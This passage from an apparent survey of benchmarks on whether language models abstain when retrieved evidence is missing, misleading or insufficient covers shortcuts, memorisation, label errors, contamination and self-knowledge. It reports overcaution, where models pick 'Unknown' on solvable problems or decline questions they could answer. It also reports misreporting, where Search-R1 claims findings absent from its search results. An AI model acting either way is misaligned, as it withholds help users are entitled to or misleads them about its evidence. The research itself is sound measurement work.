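| Qwen3-8B | 15.2 → 90.7 | 12.3 → 97.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4 → 99.6 | 41.3 → 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 → 34.2 | 40.7 → 80.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8 → 1.6 | 2.3 → 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4 → 2.7 | 2.0 → 4.7 |
| Search-R1 | 0 → 0.8 | 0 → 0.7 |

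The Qwen models almost always abstained when the tool reported that it had found nothing. They therefore seem to have answered wrongly with the ordinary tool because they failed to recognise that the passages were useless, not because they were unwilling to abstain.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory instead. This is defensible, because the prompt asked for "unknown" only if the model could not answer the question. But with the tool's message, Opus answered 46.3 per cent of the Natural Questions items correctly and another 46.3 per cent incorrectly. The scoring looks for an exact form of the answer, so the true error rate is probably somewhat lower. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" unless the search results supported an answer affected these two models more than the tool's message did, but it raised their abstention rates only to between 11 and 21 per cent.

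Search-R1 is a small model whose training rewarded it only for matching the reference answer, so abstaining never earned a reward. After the message, it searched more but still answered. In 72 per cent of these wrong answers, its reasoning reported a finding that was not in its search results. In one case, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius" after four searches that returned nothing.

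Haiku's abstention rate depended heavily on the wording of the message. On Natural Questions, it abstained 25.3 per cent of the time when the tool returned an empty list, 34.2 per cent with the explanation, and 69.6 per cent when the explanation also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". Placing a low-confidence warning above the usual passages hardly helped, with abstention at 17.5 per cent, apparently because the agent still used the passages.

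In practice, the tool itself has to detect when a search has failed. Chandradevan and colleagues tried a detector that uses only the pattern of relevance scores in the results, set to give false alarms on about 5 per cent of answerable questions. With Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions, it sent the message for only 16 per cent of the unanswerable questions, and the abstention rate rose from 15.2 to 25.7 per cent. A language model that judged each passage caught 61 per cent of the unanswerable questions, but it also reported a miss at least once on 28 per cent of the answerable ones. An agent that follows the tool's reports will also abstain on many of those answerable questions.

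### True evidence for a different question

A search can also return an accurate page that answers a slightly different question. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released between 2000 and 2009. A page that correctly gives the number for 2001 to 2009 looks like it answers the question, but the number for 2000 to 2009 is different. The agent has to compare the dates on the page with the dates in the question, because checking the page for errors would find none.

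Researchers rewrote benchmark questions so that the answer changed, then added material answering the rewritten questions to the search results for the originals. They ran three agents on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations of agent and benchmark. The largest fall was from 69.3 to 52.0 per cent, for Tongyi Deep Research, an open model built for search. These losses are far smaller than those in *DRNoise*, perhaps because the original question contains the information the agent needs to reject the added material.

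Every agent sometimes gave the answer to the neighbouring question, at rates from 5 to 36 per cent. On the benchmark where Tongyi lost the most, it gave the neighbouring question's answer to 20.7 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points on the same benchmark. Both agents saw excerpts from the added pages in every run that Zhang and colleagues examined, but Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs out of 100 and Gemini in only 2. Some of Gemini's resistance may therefore come from choosing what to read, which a model given a fixed context can't do.

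A page about a neighbouring question can also be useful. On BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0 to 52.3 per cent with the added material, and in at least one case it used the neighbouring answer as a clue to the right one. Filtering out every page that didn't exactly match the question would remove such clues.

When GPT-5 mini was told to keep the question's conditions fixed and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports, it gave the neighbouring answer 14.3 per cent of the time, down from 20.7 per cent. Accuracy barely changed, from 52.0 to 53.7 per cent, so other wrong answers must have replaced many of the neighbouring ones. Some of the added evidence may have been false. Three annotators checked 40 rewritten questions and confirmed that all 40 new answers were wrong for the original questions, but they could verify only 34 as right for the rewritten ones.

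## Can a model pass these tests without judging the evidence?

Models can, to some extent, pass these tests without judging the evidence. In one dataset used to test models, a program can usually pick out the context that contains the answer just by counting passages. A model can also pass because it remembers the answer, because the questions are unusually easy, or because it trained on the test items. A wrong label, on the other hand, can make a sound response look like a failure. How much each problem matters varies greatly from test to test.

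### Surface cues

Chen and colleagues audited six datasets for cues that reveal whether a context is sufficient. They grouped contexts built from the same source, such as one question or one paragraph, and paired every sufficient context in a group with every insufficient one. A scoring program gives each context a number, which should be higher if the evidence is sufficient. Pairwise accuracy measures how often the program ranks a pair correctly, with ties counted as half:

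pairwise accuracy = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a program gives the full *Parasite* context 0.8, the version with the award passage 0.6 and the version with a passage deleted 0.8. It ranks one pair correctly and ties on the other. A tie counts as half, so its pairwise accuracy is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Comparing contexts only within a group prevents a program from scoring well by recognising topics. If contexts from all groups were pooled and most film questions had sufficient contexts, a program could score well by giving every film question a high score.

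The simplest cue is the share of the question's words that appear in the passage. On SQuAD 2.0, this share alone separates answerable questions from unrelated ones with a pairwise accuracy of 0.993, so a test that pairs passages with unrelated questions requires almost no reading. When the unanswerable questions are ones that crowdworkers wrote about the same paragraph, the accuracy is 0.573. Rajpurkar and colleagues' rules for writing those questions removed most of this cue.

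Chen and colleagues then measured four cues in all six datasets:

- Passage count is the number of passages in the context.
- Lowest coverage is based on the share of the question's words found in each passage, with rare words counting for more. The score is the share for the worst-matching passage.
- The question-only classifier learns to predict the label from the question's words.
- The passage-only classifier learns to predict it from the words of the passages.

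The table gives the pairwise accuracy of each cue. An arrow shows the change after the researchers added the same 20 passages to both sides of every pair. A program could also use a cue that scores well below 0.5 by reversing its choices.

| Dataset | Passage count | Question only | Lowest coverage | Passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.577 → 0.535 | 0.500 → 0.484 |
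| IIRC | 0.891 | 0.691 | 0.248 → 0.500 | 0.839 → 0.665 |
| NeoQA | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.489 → 0.500 | 0.568 → 0.515 |
| HotpotQA | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.941 → 0.510 | 0.763 → 0.743 |
| MuSiQue | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.524 → 0.502 | 0.759 → 0.768 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.939 → 0.544 | 0.500 → 0.490 |

In IIRC, a dataset about incomplete information, each question comes with its own set of passages, and the answerable questions tend to have more of them. In the HotpotQA pairs, both sides have the same number of passages, but the replacement passage is easy to spot. It typically contains 4.6 per cent of the question's weighted words, compared with 44.8 per cent for the passage it replaced, and it has the lowest share of any passage in its context 94 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues took these replacements from other questions' passages, and half of them have a title that shares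 a word with the original's. MuSiQue's creators searched for distractors that resembled the question, and picking out the passage with the lowest share is nearly useless there. This is a good reason to choose hard negatives with a retriever.

Adding the same passages to both sides removes only cues that depend on the worst-matching passage. An added passage usually matches the question even less well than the replacement did, so it becomes the worst match on both sides. On HotpotQA, this produces a tie in 97.9 per cent of pairs. But the replacement is still in the context, and a classifier that reads all the passages can use whatever else distinguishes it. Adding 20 passages to each side also doesn't change the wording of the questions or any difference in passage count. The longer context is harder to read, so if a model's score falls, the cause may be a lost cue or the extra text.

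Cues in the wording of questions are hard to remove. For the set based on new Wikipedia articles, a language model wrote answerable and unanswerable questions about each passage. Chen and colleagues then removed the 8 per cent of groups that were easiest to predict from the questions alone, and repeated this twice. The question-only classifier still scored 0.656.

Real search results can contain cues too. Chen and colleagues collected 3,149 pairs of search results in which one of two retrievers had found all the supporting passages and the other had not. On HotpotQA questions, a rule that always chose the retriever that searches by meaning scored 0.796, slightly more than the 0.783 that GPT-6 Luna scored by reading the passages. A model is not told which retriever supplied a context, but the two may return recognisably different kinds of passage.

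### Do models use the cues?

The audit shows that a program could exploit a cue, but it doesn't prove that language models do. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on pairs that match on one cue. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of GPT-6 Luna and the much smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B on all pairs, then on the matched pairs. Both models judged whether the context was sufficient, though with different prompts.

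| Dataset | What matches | Matched pairs | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Lowest coverage | 771 | 0.764 → 0.709 | 0.684 → 0.619 |
| IIRC | Number of passages | 414 | 0.813 → 0.774 | 0.579 → 0.599 |
| MuSiQue | The answer's words appear on both sides | 1,796 | 0.788 → 0.730 | 0.569 → 0.564 |
| NeoQA | Number of supporting passages | 832 | 0.676 → 0.567 | 0.500 → 0.112 |

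GPT-6 Luna's scores fell by 4 to 11 points out of 100 but stayed above chance, so cues can explain only part of its performance. The drops may overstate the effect of the cues, because matched pairs may be harder for other reasons. The score of Chen and colleagues' specialised scorer fell further on IIRC, from 0.926 to 0.773.

The NeoQA result for the small model is the clearest sign of a shortcut. In 831 of the 832 matched pairs, the sufficient context has fewer passages than the insufficient one. The small model ranked the insufficient context higher in almost nine out of ten pairs, which suggests that it treated more text as better evidence. Two other scoring methods that use only the best-matching passage also scored below 0.5 on these pairs, probably because a larger set of passages is more likely to contain a good match.

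Each comparison controls for only one cue. When NeoQA pairs were matched on the number of supporting passages, nearly every pair still differed in the total number of passages, and matching on both would have left almost no pairs to test.

### Learning the shortcut from random passages

A model is more likely to rely on a cue if its training rewards doing so. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) followed an earlier method for teaching abstention. They trained T5 on questions from Natural Questions, pairing some with a passage that answered them and others with a random passage and the target response "unanswerable". They then tested it with random passages and with two kinds of passage written by ChatGPT. One kind discussed the question without giving the answer. For a question about who plays King Joffrey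 in *Game of Thrones*, the passage contained praise for the actor's performance but not his name. The other kind mentioned the answer, in this case Jack Gleeson, in an unrelated setting, such as a walk through Dublin.

The table shows how often the larger of two T5 models abstained. It should have done so every time.

| Training data | Random passage (%) | Discusses the question (%) | Mentions the answer (%) |
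|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions and random passages | 98.0 | 1.1 | 68.1 |
| The same, plus unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 | 98.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The first model had apparently learned to check whether the passage was about the question, which was all its training required. Someone who tested it only with random passages would have concluded that it recognised missing evidence almost perfectly. A search engine rarely returns a random page, so in practice the model would have answered nearly every time.

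Adding the SQuAD 2.0 questions produced near-perfect scores, but the model may have achieved them without judging the evidence, because the test contained no ChatGPT passages that answered the question. A model that abstained whenever a passage read like ChatGPT's vague prose would have got the same scores. Abdumalikov and colleagues could rule this out by having ChatGPT write passages that give the answer and checking that the model still responds.

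### Answers from memory

A model that answers from memory can be right without the evidence and can resist a false passage without judging it. Memory can also affect which words a model copies. In another experiment, Abdumalikov and colleagues used T5 models that had never learned to abstain. ChatGPT wrote passages that discussed the question and then mentioned the right answer without connecting the two. The larger model extracted that answer 70.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the right answer with another name of the same type, the model extracted the new name only 60.2 per cent of the time. This difference of about ten points suggests that the model somewhat preferred answers it already knew. Most of its answers needed no memory, however, since it usually picked the likely-looking name even when that name was wrong.

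The usual control, which asks questions without any context, can misjudge what a model knows. Lai and Huang sort FutureBench's questions into known and unknown for each model by asking each question only once. A question therefore counts as known if the model guesses correctly, and as unknown if the model declines to answer out of caution, even if it would have answered a differently worded version correctly. Other researchers ask several paraphrases of each question and measure how consistent the answers are.

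Partial knowledge is harder to detect. A model may fail a no-context test because it doesn't know Bong's birth year, but still know that he directed *Parasite*. If the builder has removed only the passage naming the director, the model can still find the birth year in the remaining passages. To catch this, the tester would have to ask about each step of the question separately.

### Invented news

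A more thorough remedy is to ask about events that never happened. For *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 15 fictional timelines of ten events each, with 1,800 news articles about them. They checked the names of people, places and organisations against Wikipedia to exclude well-known real ones. The plot could still follow real events under invented names, so after each event they had GPT-4o propose several incompatible continuations and chose one at random.

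A model that correctly fills a gap in invented news must be guessing, because it cannot have learned the missing fact. In other datasets, such guesses look like knowledge. Glockner and colleagues removed different parts of the evidence for multi-hop questions and tested seven models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models had most difficulty when the answer remained but the fact linking it to the question was missing. When they failed to decline these questions, 69.7 to 90.7 per cent of their answers were the ones the full evidence would have supported. In the *Parasite* example, this would mean answering "1969" without evidence that Bong directed the film.

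Models can still guess some answers when the facts are invented. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a sample of four-option questions without the articles, so chance was 25 per cent. It scored 24.4 per cent on questions about the time between two events, but 53.6 per cent on multi-hop questions. They found no obvious clues in the questions it got right. They suggest that a language model assigns some answers a higher probability because a related model wrote them. Whatever the cause, a benchmark with invented facts still needs a no-context test, and models' scores on the benchmark should be compared with that baseline instead of with chance.

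### Events after training

Asking about events after a model's training is another way to exclude memory, but the stated training cutoff is an unreliable guide to what a model knows. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo multiple-choice questions from weekly news quizzes, without any articles. Its stated cutoff was December 2023, but its accuracy dropped sharply around March 2023. Their suggested explanation is that developers state the latest possible date, while coverage of particular sources may end earlier. A test builder who assumed the model knew the news from summer 2023 would have misclassified many questions. On later news, the model still scored above the chance rate of 25 per cent, probably because it could rule out some options by common sense.

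This explains why Lai and Huang group the events in FutureBench by date but rely on the no-context test to decide what each model has learned. The ageing of questions is a problem for DeclineCraft but useful in FutureBench. Once a new model's training period covers a set of events, the same questions and false passages can test whether the model resists errors about events it could have learned about.

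### Wrong labels

A label can be wrong because an annotator overlooked the answer. If *e* is the share of supposedly unanswerable questions that do have an answer in the passage, *a* is the model's abstention rate on the truly unanswerable ones and *f* is its abstention rate on the mislabelled ones, then:

measured abstention rate = (1 − *e*)*a* + *ef*

In SQuAD 2.0, *e*, the share of questions labelled unanswerable that do have answers, is about 0.07. A model that abstains on 95 per cent of the truly unanswerable questions and 5 per cent of the mislabelled ones would score 88.7 per cent, while a model that abstains on every question would score 100 per cent. Labelling errors of this size hardly affect a comparison between models 40 points apart, but they can reverse the order of two good models.

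A test can also penalise a model that judges the evidence correctly. Chen and colleagues note that Joren and colleagues found many contexts labelled as supporting the answer to be insufficient. A model that declines to answer in such a case is right, but the test counts its response as a false abstention.

In Natural Questions, the larger problem is that the "unanswerable" label covers unrelated cases. Abdumalikov and colleagues point out that it combines questions for which annotators found no relevant passage with questions for which they found one that gave no short answer. The former made up 50.5 per cent of the questions the dataset's creators started with, and the latter 14.7 per cent. Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, looked more closely at a random sample of 100 questions with this label:

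| Reason | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The document lacks the answer | 42 | – |
| Not a question | 20 | "all I want for christmas is you mariah carey tour" |
| Wikipedia is unlikely to have the answer | 12 | – |
| Incomplete or open-ended | 7 | "the south west wind blows across nigeria between" |
| Vague | 4 | – |
| No source is likely to have the answer | 3 | What guides Santa home after he has delivered the presents |
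| Refers to something unstated | 3 | How to get to Warsaw, Missouri, "from here" |
| False premise | 2 | Which is the only fruit without seeds |
| Unknown | 7 | – |

Asai and Choi's count, given earlier, put simple missing facts at 25 per cent. The two figures do not really conflict, because Asai and Choi counted answers that need a longer explanation or several paragraphs separately. Ravichander and colleagues drew their sample from questions that had already passed a filter for vague and malformed ones, so such filters miss a good deal.

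The best remedy is to define the fault before building the context and then have people check the result. In NeoQA, each question depends on particular sentences about the invented events, so a program can work out from the chosen articles whether the evidence is sufficient. Three annotators checked 350 cases, and their majority verdict matched the label in 94 per cent. They agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.516, so individual readers still find many cases hard.

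### Which questions survive

Checks like these discard many questions, and those that remain may not be typical. Glockner and colleagues dropped 42.5 per cent of their generated questions because GPT-4o could not answer them from the sentences it had used to write them. Some of those questions were presumably defective, but others may just have been difficult.

RefusalBench deliberately uses easy questions. Muhamed and colleagues built the single-passage set from 100 questions drawn at random from those that all the leading models in their study had answered correctly. They chose the 100 questions for the ten-passage set in a similar way. If a leading model fails after the question or passage is changed, the change is probably responsible, because the model could answer the original. The smaller models in the study were not used to select the questions, so a model with half a billion parameters,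 for example, may fail an altered question because it could not answer the original either.

RefusalBench also excludes questions that no leading model would answer correctly even with good evidence, although people ask search assistants many such questions. Its scores therefore cannot show whether a model is worse at noticing faults when the passage is hard to follow, or more cautious.

As a side effect of how Setiawan makes false passages in GRAB-RAG, only questions with easily swapped answers are eligible for the misleading condition. With good evidence, the models were more accurate on the eligible questions than on the excluded ones, by 22.6 percentage points for Natural Questions and 10.7 for HotpotQA. Setiawan argues that this makes the main finding conservative, since the models were misled even on easy questions.

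The argument is not entirely convincing. Eligible questions are easy partly because their answers are short phrases that a model can readily copy from the passage. This also makes a planted answer easy to copy, so models might be misled less often on the excluded questions. Setiawan's comparison between missing and misleading evidence is more reliable because it uses the same eligible questions for both. The selection therefore cannot create the gap between the two conditions, though the size of the gap may differ on other questions.

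Sorting by memory has a similar effect. Of the 1,825 older FutureBench questions used for this analysis, DeepSeek-V3 could answer 749 from memory and GPT-5.1 could answer 1,422. GPT-5.1's set must include many questions that DeepSeek-V3 could not answer, and these are probably about less prominent events. Comparing the two models on the questions each can answer from memory therefore tests them partly on different material. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both can answer from memory, though that set would be smaller and easier.

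### Contamination and fresh questions

If a public benchmark ends up in a model's training data, the model may memorise the expected response to each item, including when to abstain. Setiawan acknowledges that GRAB-RAG does not rule out this contamination, since its questions come from two old and widely used datasets. Using invented facts does not prevent the problem, because a model trained on NeoQA's articles can learn their fictional events. Glockner and colleagues therefore released the dataset in encrypted form, under a licence that forbids modified versions.

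Muhamed and colleagues' theorem compares a fixed set of items with one that testers renew for every round. Let *g*ₜ be a model's average score on all the relevant test cases in round *t*. A static benchmark estimates it from *n* items chosen once at the start, while a renewed benchmark uses *m*ₜ fresh items in each round. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all rounds, between *g*ₜ and the average at the start. For an acceptable error ε that is larger than Δ, the theorem limits the probability that the estimate is off by more than ε in at least one round:

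static benchmark: probability ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*(ε − Δ)²)

renewed benchmark: probability ≤ the sum over rounds of 2 exp(−2*m*ₜε²)

If Δ is at least ε, the static benchmark has no guarantee. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent samples is likely to be from the true mean. In the static case, the total error is at most the sampling error plus the drift Δ, so the sampling error has to stay below ε − Δ. The renewed case has no drift, but any round could draw an unlucky sample, so the probabilities of this are added across rounds.

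The table applies these formulas to 1,600 items, the size of RefusalBench's single-passage set, and an acceptable error of 5 percentage points.

| Rounds | Static, no drift | Static, drift of 3 points | Renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0007 | 0.56 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Without drift, the static benchmark has the better guarantee because its sample is drawn only once, so there is only one chance of an unlucky sample. If there is drift, the renewed benchmark is better for a long time, but its guarantee weakens with each round. A tester can compensate with larger samples. Keeping the total probability of an unlucky sample below 5 per cent requires 1,199 items per round for ten rounds and 1,659 for a hundred. The requirement grows slowly, but no fixed sample size is enough for an unlimited series of rounds.

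These figures assume that the items are independent, but RefusalBench's 1,600 items are variations on 100 questions, so a model that misreads one passage may fail on several of them. If only the 100 original questions count as independent samples, the formula gives 1.21 for a single round, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The actual error may still be small, but a tester would need many more original questions to apply the theorem with confidence.

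More seriously, the theorem does not describe memorisation. Muhamed and colleagues interpret Δ as contamination, but they define it as a change in the model's average over all relevant cases. Suppose a model memorises the 1,600 static items and scores 100 per cent on them, but would score 60 per cent on new items of the same kind. The relevant cases have not changed, so Δ is zero and the formula gives an error below 5 points with near certainty, when the real error is 40 points. The formula fails because Hoeffding's inequality requires the items to be chosen independently of the model, and they are not independent of a model that has trained on them.

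Their practical advice is still sound, for a simpler reason. A model cannot have memorised items that did not exist when it was trained, so a fresh random sample gives an unbiased estimate of its average score on items of that kind. But that average may not represent the ability to recognise faulty evidence. RefusalBench's instructions for altering questions and passages are public. A developer could use them to produce training data, and the model might learn that a certain type of edit calls for a certain refusal code. Fresh items would then measure how well it recognises those edits. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but argue that the model would still have to apply what it learned to new passages. Testing the same model on faults produced in a different way, such as those in real search results, would help to show whether it had learned more than the edits.

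New questions can also be easier or harder than the old ones, so if a model scores 10 points higher on this year's questions than its predecessor did on last year's, the model may have improved or the questions may have become easier. Lai and Huang therefore recommend rerunning a fixed set of questions and reporting the results separately from those on new events. The fixed set keeps difficulty constant, but models can memorise it, which is less likely with questions about new events. Running the older model on the new questions as well would show how much of the change in scores comes from the questions.

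## Does declining to answer show that a model knows it would be wrong?

Declining to answer does not by itself show that a model knows it would be wrong. The passages may lack the answer, the prompt may offer an easy way out, or the model may have low confidence, and in all three cases its answer could still have been right. Many benchmarks nevertheless invite this inference:

1. The model abstains more often when the evidence is bad.
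2. It therefore recognises that the evidence is bad.
3. It therefore knows that its own answer would be wrong.

A model may decline to answer because of a surface cue, a remembered fact or the wording of the prompt, so declining does not by itself show that it recognised missing or incorrect evidence. If the model is often right with bad evidence or wrong with good evidence, then recognising bad evidence does not show that it knows its answer would be wrong.

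### What a score has to show

Designers of personality tests face a similar problem, because they cannot observe a trait directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, which is how far its scores support claims about what they want to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Its 29 expert reviewers found that 53.4 per cent of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity. This is a lenient count, because an argument that the design captured what users want could count as evidence. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

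One of their recommendations is to measure only the intended ability. If a task also requires general knowledge or a strict answer format, benchmark builders should test those separately. A benchmark that claims to measure whether a model knows its own errors should therefore not give a model a higher score just for getting better at reading passages, or at choosing "unknown" when the prompt mentions it.

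### Predicting one's own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied self-knowledge more directly, before most of these benchmarks existed. It defined two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct, after seeing that answer. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, judged before it gives any answer.

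*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* trained a model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question. The model first answered each question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". An extra output added to the model learned to predict the label. The training target therefore reflected how often the model answered correctly, which a test of insufficient evidence does not measure.

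P(IK) also changed when a passage was added, although the training had used only bare questions. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, a model with 52 billion parameters gave a P(IK) of 18 per cent. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame placed before the question, P(IK) rose to 78 per cent. A good estimate of success should behave this way, but it means that P(IK) depends on both the model's memory and the passage. When P(IK) is low, the answer may be missing from the passage, from the model's memory, or from both.

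If a model can tell that a false passage will mislead it, the passage should lower P(IK). Kadavath and colleagues came closest to testing this when they added hints that led to wrong answers to a set of maths problems. P(IK) was lower with bad hints than with good ones, but the bad hints still partly fooled the models.

In *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked models whether they would give up on a question, had them answer it, and then asked whether the answer was right. The table shows some of the results on Natural Questions, without passages and with passages from a retriever that searches by meaning.

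| Model | Passages | Answers right (%) | Gives up in advance (%) | Calls its answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | no | 34.6 | 15.2 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 43.6 | 12.6 | 66.4 |
| ChatGPT | no | 33.4 | 57.4 | 84.4 |
| ChatGPT | yes | 39.4 | 26.6 | 68.8 |
| Llama 2 | no | 16.6 | 6.6 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 | yes | 33.4 | 24.8 | 5.2 |

The scoring required an exact match with the reference answer, so the true accuracy was probably higher and the overconfidence smaller than in the table. Even so, the models' decisions to give up clearly differ from their later judgements of their answers. With passages, GPT-4 gave up slightly less often but rejected its answers much more often. Llama 2 gave up on a quarter of the questions and then rejected nearly all of its answers, a third of which were right. A model's judgement may reasonably change once it has an answer to inspect, but a change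 this large suggests that giving up in advance did not reflect a stable judgement about whether it would be wrong.

Models also declined to answer questions that they could answer. On TriviaQA with passages, Llama 2 declined 33.4 per cent of the questions, yet answered 40.7 per cent of those correctly when required to answer. These models are from 2023, and newer ones may be more consistent, but a test that records only abstentions would not detect this problem in any model.

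### Questions that nobody can answer

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, objected that the unanswerable questions in datasets such as SQuAD 2.0 depend on the passage and could become answerable with more information. Their own dataset, SelfAware, uses 1,032 questions from websites such as Quora that have no definite answer, together with 2,337 answerable ones. They sorted a sample of 100 unanswerable questions into five kinds:

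| Kind | Example | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matter of taste | Whether one would rather visit space or the deep sea | 27 |
| No scientific consensus | Whether there is life elsewhere in the universe | 25 |
| Philosophical | How God could be born from nothing | 23 |
| Speculation about the future | What the fastest transport will be in 2050 | 15 |
| Too many variables | How long savings last if someone spends "3 or 5" dollars a week | 10 |

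These questions are a problematic test of self-knowledge because a model can recognise them by their type, without knowing anything about itself. Nobody can say what the fastest transport will be in 2050, so the right response is the same for every model. Whether a model should answer a question about the birth year of an obscure director, however, may depend on what that model knows.

SelfAware can even penalise a model for recognising what it does not know. Expressing uncertainty counts as correct on the unanswerable questions and as a mistake on the answerable ones. But GPT-4 got only 42.6 per cent of the answerable questions right, and it would have lost points for expressing justified doubt about the rest. Its score of 75.5 out of 100, compared with 84.9 for two human volunteers, is therefore better read as a measure of how well it recognises certain kinds of question.

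### Sufficient evidence and right answers

Sufficiency depends only on the question and the passages, as Chen and colleagues argue, but whether an answer would be wrong also depends on the model. The table shows how the two properties combine in the *Parasite* example.

| | The model's answer would be right | The model's answer would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient evidence** | The passages give 1969 and the model reads them correctly. Good judgement of the evidence and good self-knowledge both favour answering. | The model misreads the passages, or they give the false year 1972 and it repeats it. Judging sufficiency favours answering, but self-knowledge favours declining. |
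| **Insufficient evidence** | The birth year is missing but the model remembers 1969. Judging sufficiency favours declining, but self-knowledge favours answering. | The birth year is missing and the model would invent 1970. Both favour declining. |

If a model answers when the passages support an answer and it would be right, and declines when they don't and it would be wrong, it could be judging either the passages or its own chance of being right. Only cases where the passages support a wrong answer, or where they fall short but the model would still be right, can separate these abilities. Declining to repeat a false year from a passage, or answering from reliable memory when the passages fall short, would suggest that the model knows whether it would be right. However, some tests, such as GRAB-RAG, mark an answer from memory as a failure.

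A simple calculation shows how far a perfect judge of sufficiency could be from perfect self-knowledge. Let *s* be the share of contexts that are sufficient, *a* the model's accuracy with them, and *b* its accuracy with insufficient contexts when it has to answer. If the model answers whenever the evidence is sufficient and declines otherwise, its decision matches the correctness of its own answer with probability:

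agreement = *sa* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)

Suppose half of the contexts are sufficient, and the model is right 90 per cent of the time when they are. Suppose also that *b*, the share of insufficient contexts for which it is still right, is between 35 and 62 per cent, the range that Joren and colleagues found for models that could also abstain. Whether the context is sufficient then matches whether the model's answer would be right in 64 to 78 per cent of cases. A model that judged sufficiency perfectly, and answered only when the context was sufficient, could therefore make the wrong decision about its own answer in 22 to 36 per cent of cases.

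Confidence in an answer can also be a poor guide to sufficiency. On NeoQA, the dataset of invented news, Chen and colleagues tested four methods that read an answer after a model has produced it:

- P(True) asks the model whether the answer is correct.
- Attribution checks whether the passages support the answer.
- Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers.
- FLARE looks for low-probability words in the answer.

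Their pairwise accuracies were 0.520, 0.517, 0.505 and 0.503, barely better than guessing. Chen and colleagues' own scorer, which uses only the question and the passages, reached 0.773.

Part of this gap comes from how the test was set up. The answers came from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the scorer's accuracy fell to 0.644 on NeoQA pairs with equal numbers of supporting passages. On SQuAD 2.0, attribution scored slightly higher than the scorer (0.699 versus 0.684).

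Chen and colleagues compared the four methods with whether the evidence was sufficient, not with whether the answers were correct, so the result also does not show that the methods are bad at predicting errors. When models answered NeoQA questions that lacked a linking fact, they usually gave the answer that the full evidence would have supported. High confidence in such an answer is misplaced as a judgement of the evidence but accurate as a prediction that the answer is correct. The comparison supports treating recognising insufficient evidence and predicting errors as separate abilities, but measuring self-knowledge would require the accuracy of each answer.

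### What causes abstention

The inference also requires that the model declines because of the evidence or its assessment of its own answer. Experiments that change other parts of the test show that the cause is often something else.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for an average of 34.5 per cent of the problems, although every problem had an answer. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" instead had almost the same effect. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

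When the researchers removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66 per cent right. When asked why they had abstained, the models answered in at least 94.6 per cent of cases that the problem was unanswerable, although the problems had answers and the models could solve most of them.

Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could solve the problems they declined, but their 66 per cent accuracy on these problems is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, and *k* is the share it knows, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.66, so *k* is about a third. The declined problems were also harder than average, since accuracy across all the problems was 79 per cent without the extra option. The option triggered the abstentions, but uncertainty seems to have influenced which problems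 the models declined. The option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions, so the size of its effect depends on the question format.

Low confidence is a more sensible cause of declining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. They recorded the probability that each model gave to its chosen option, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. For GPT-4o, low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and the effect of confidence was about ten times that of question difficulty or the other measures they tried.

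To test whether confidence caused the abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference between its average activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model read new questions. On the same questions, the model abstained 66.5 per cent of the time when they lowered its confidence most and 7.0 per cent when they raised it most.

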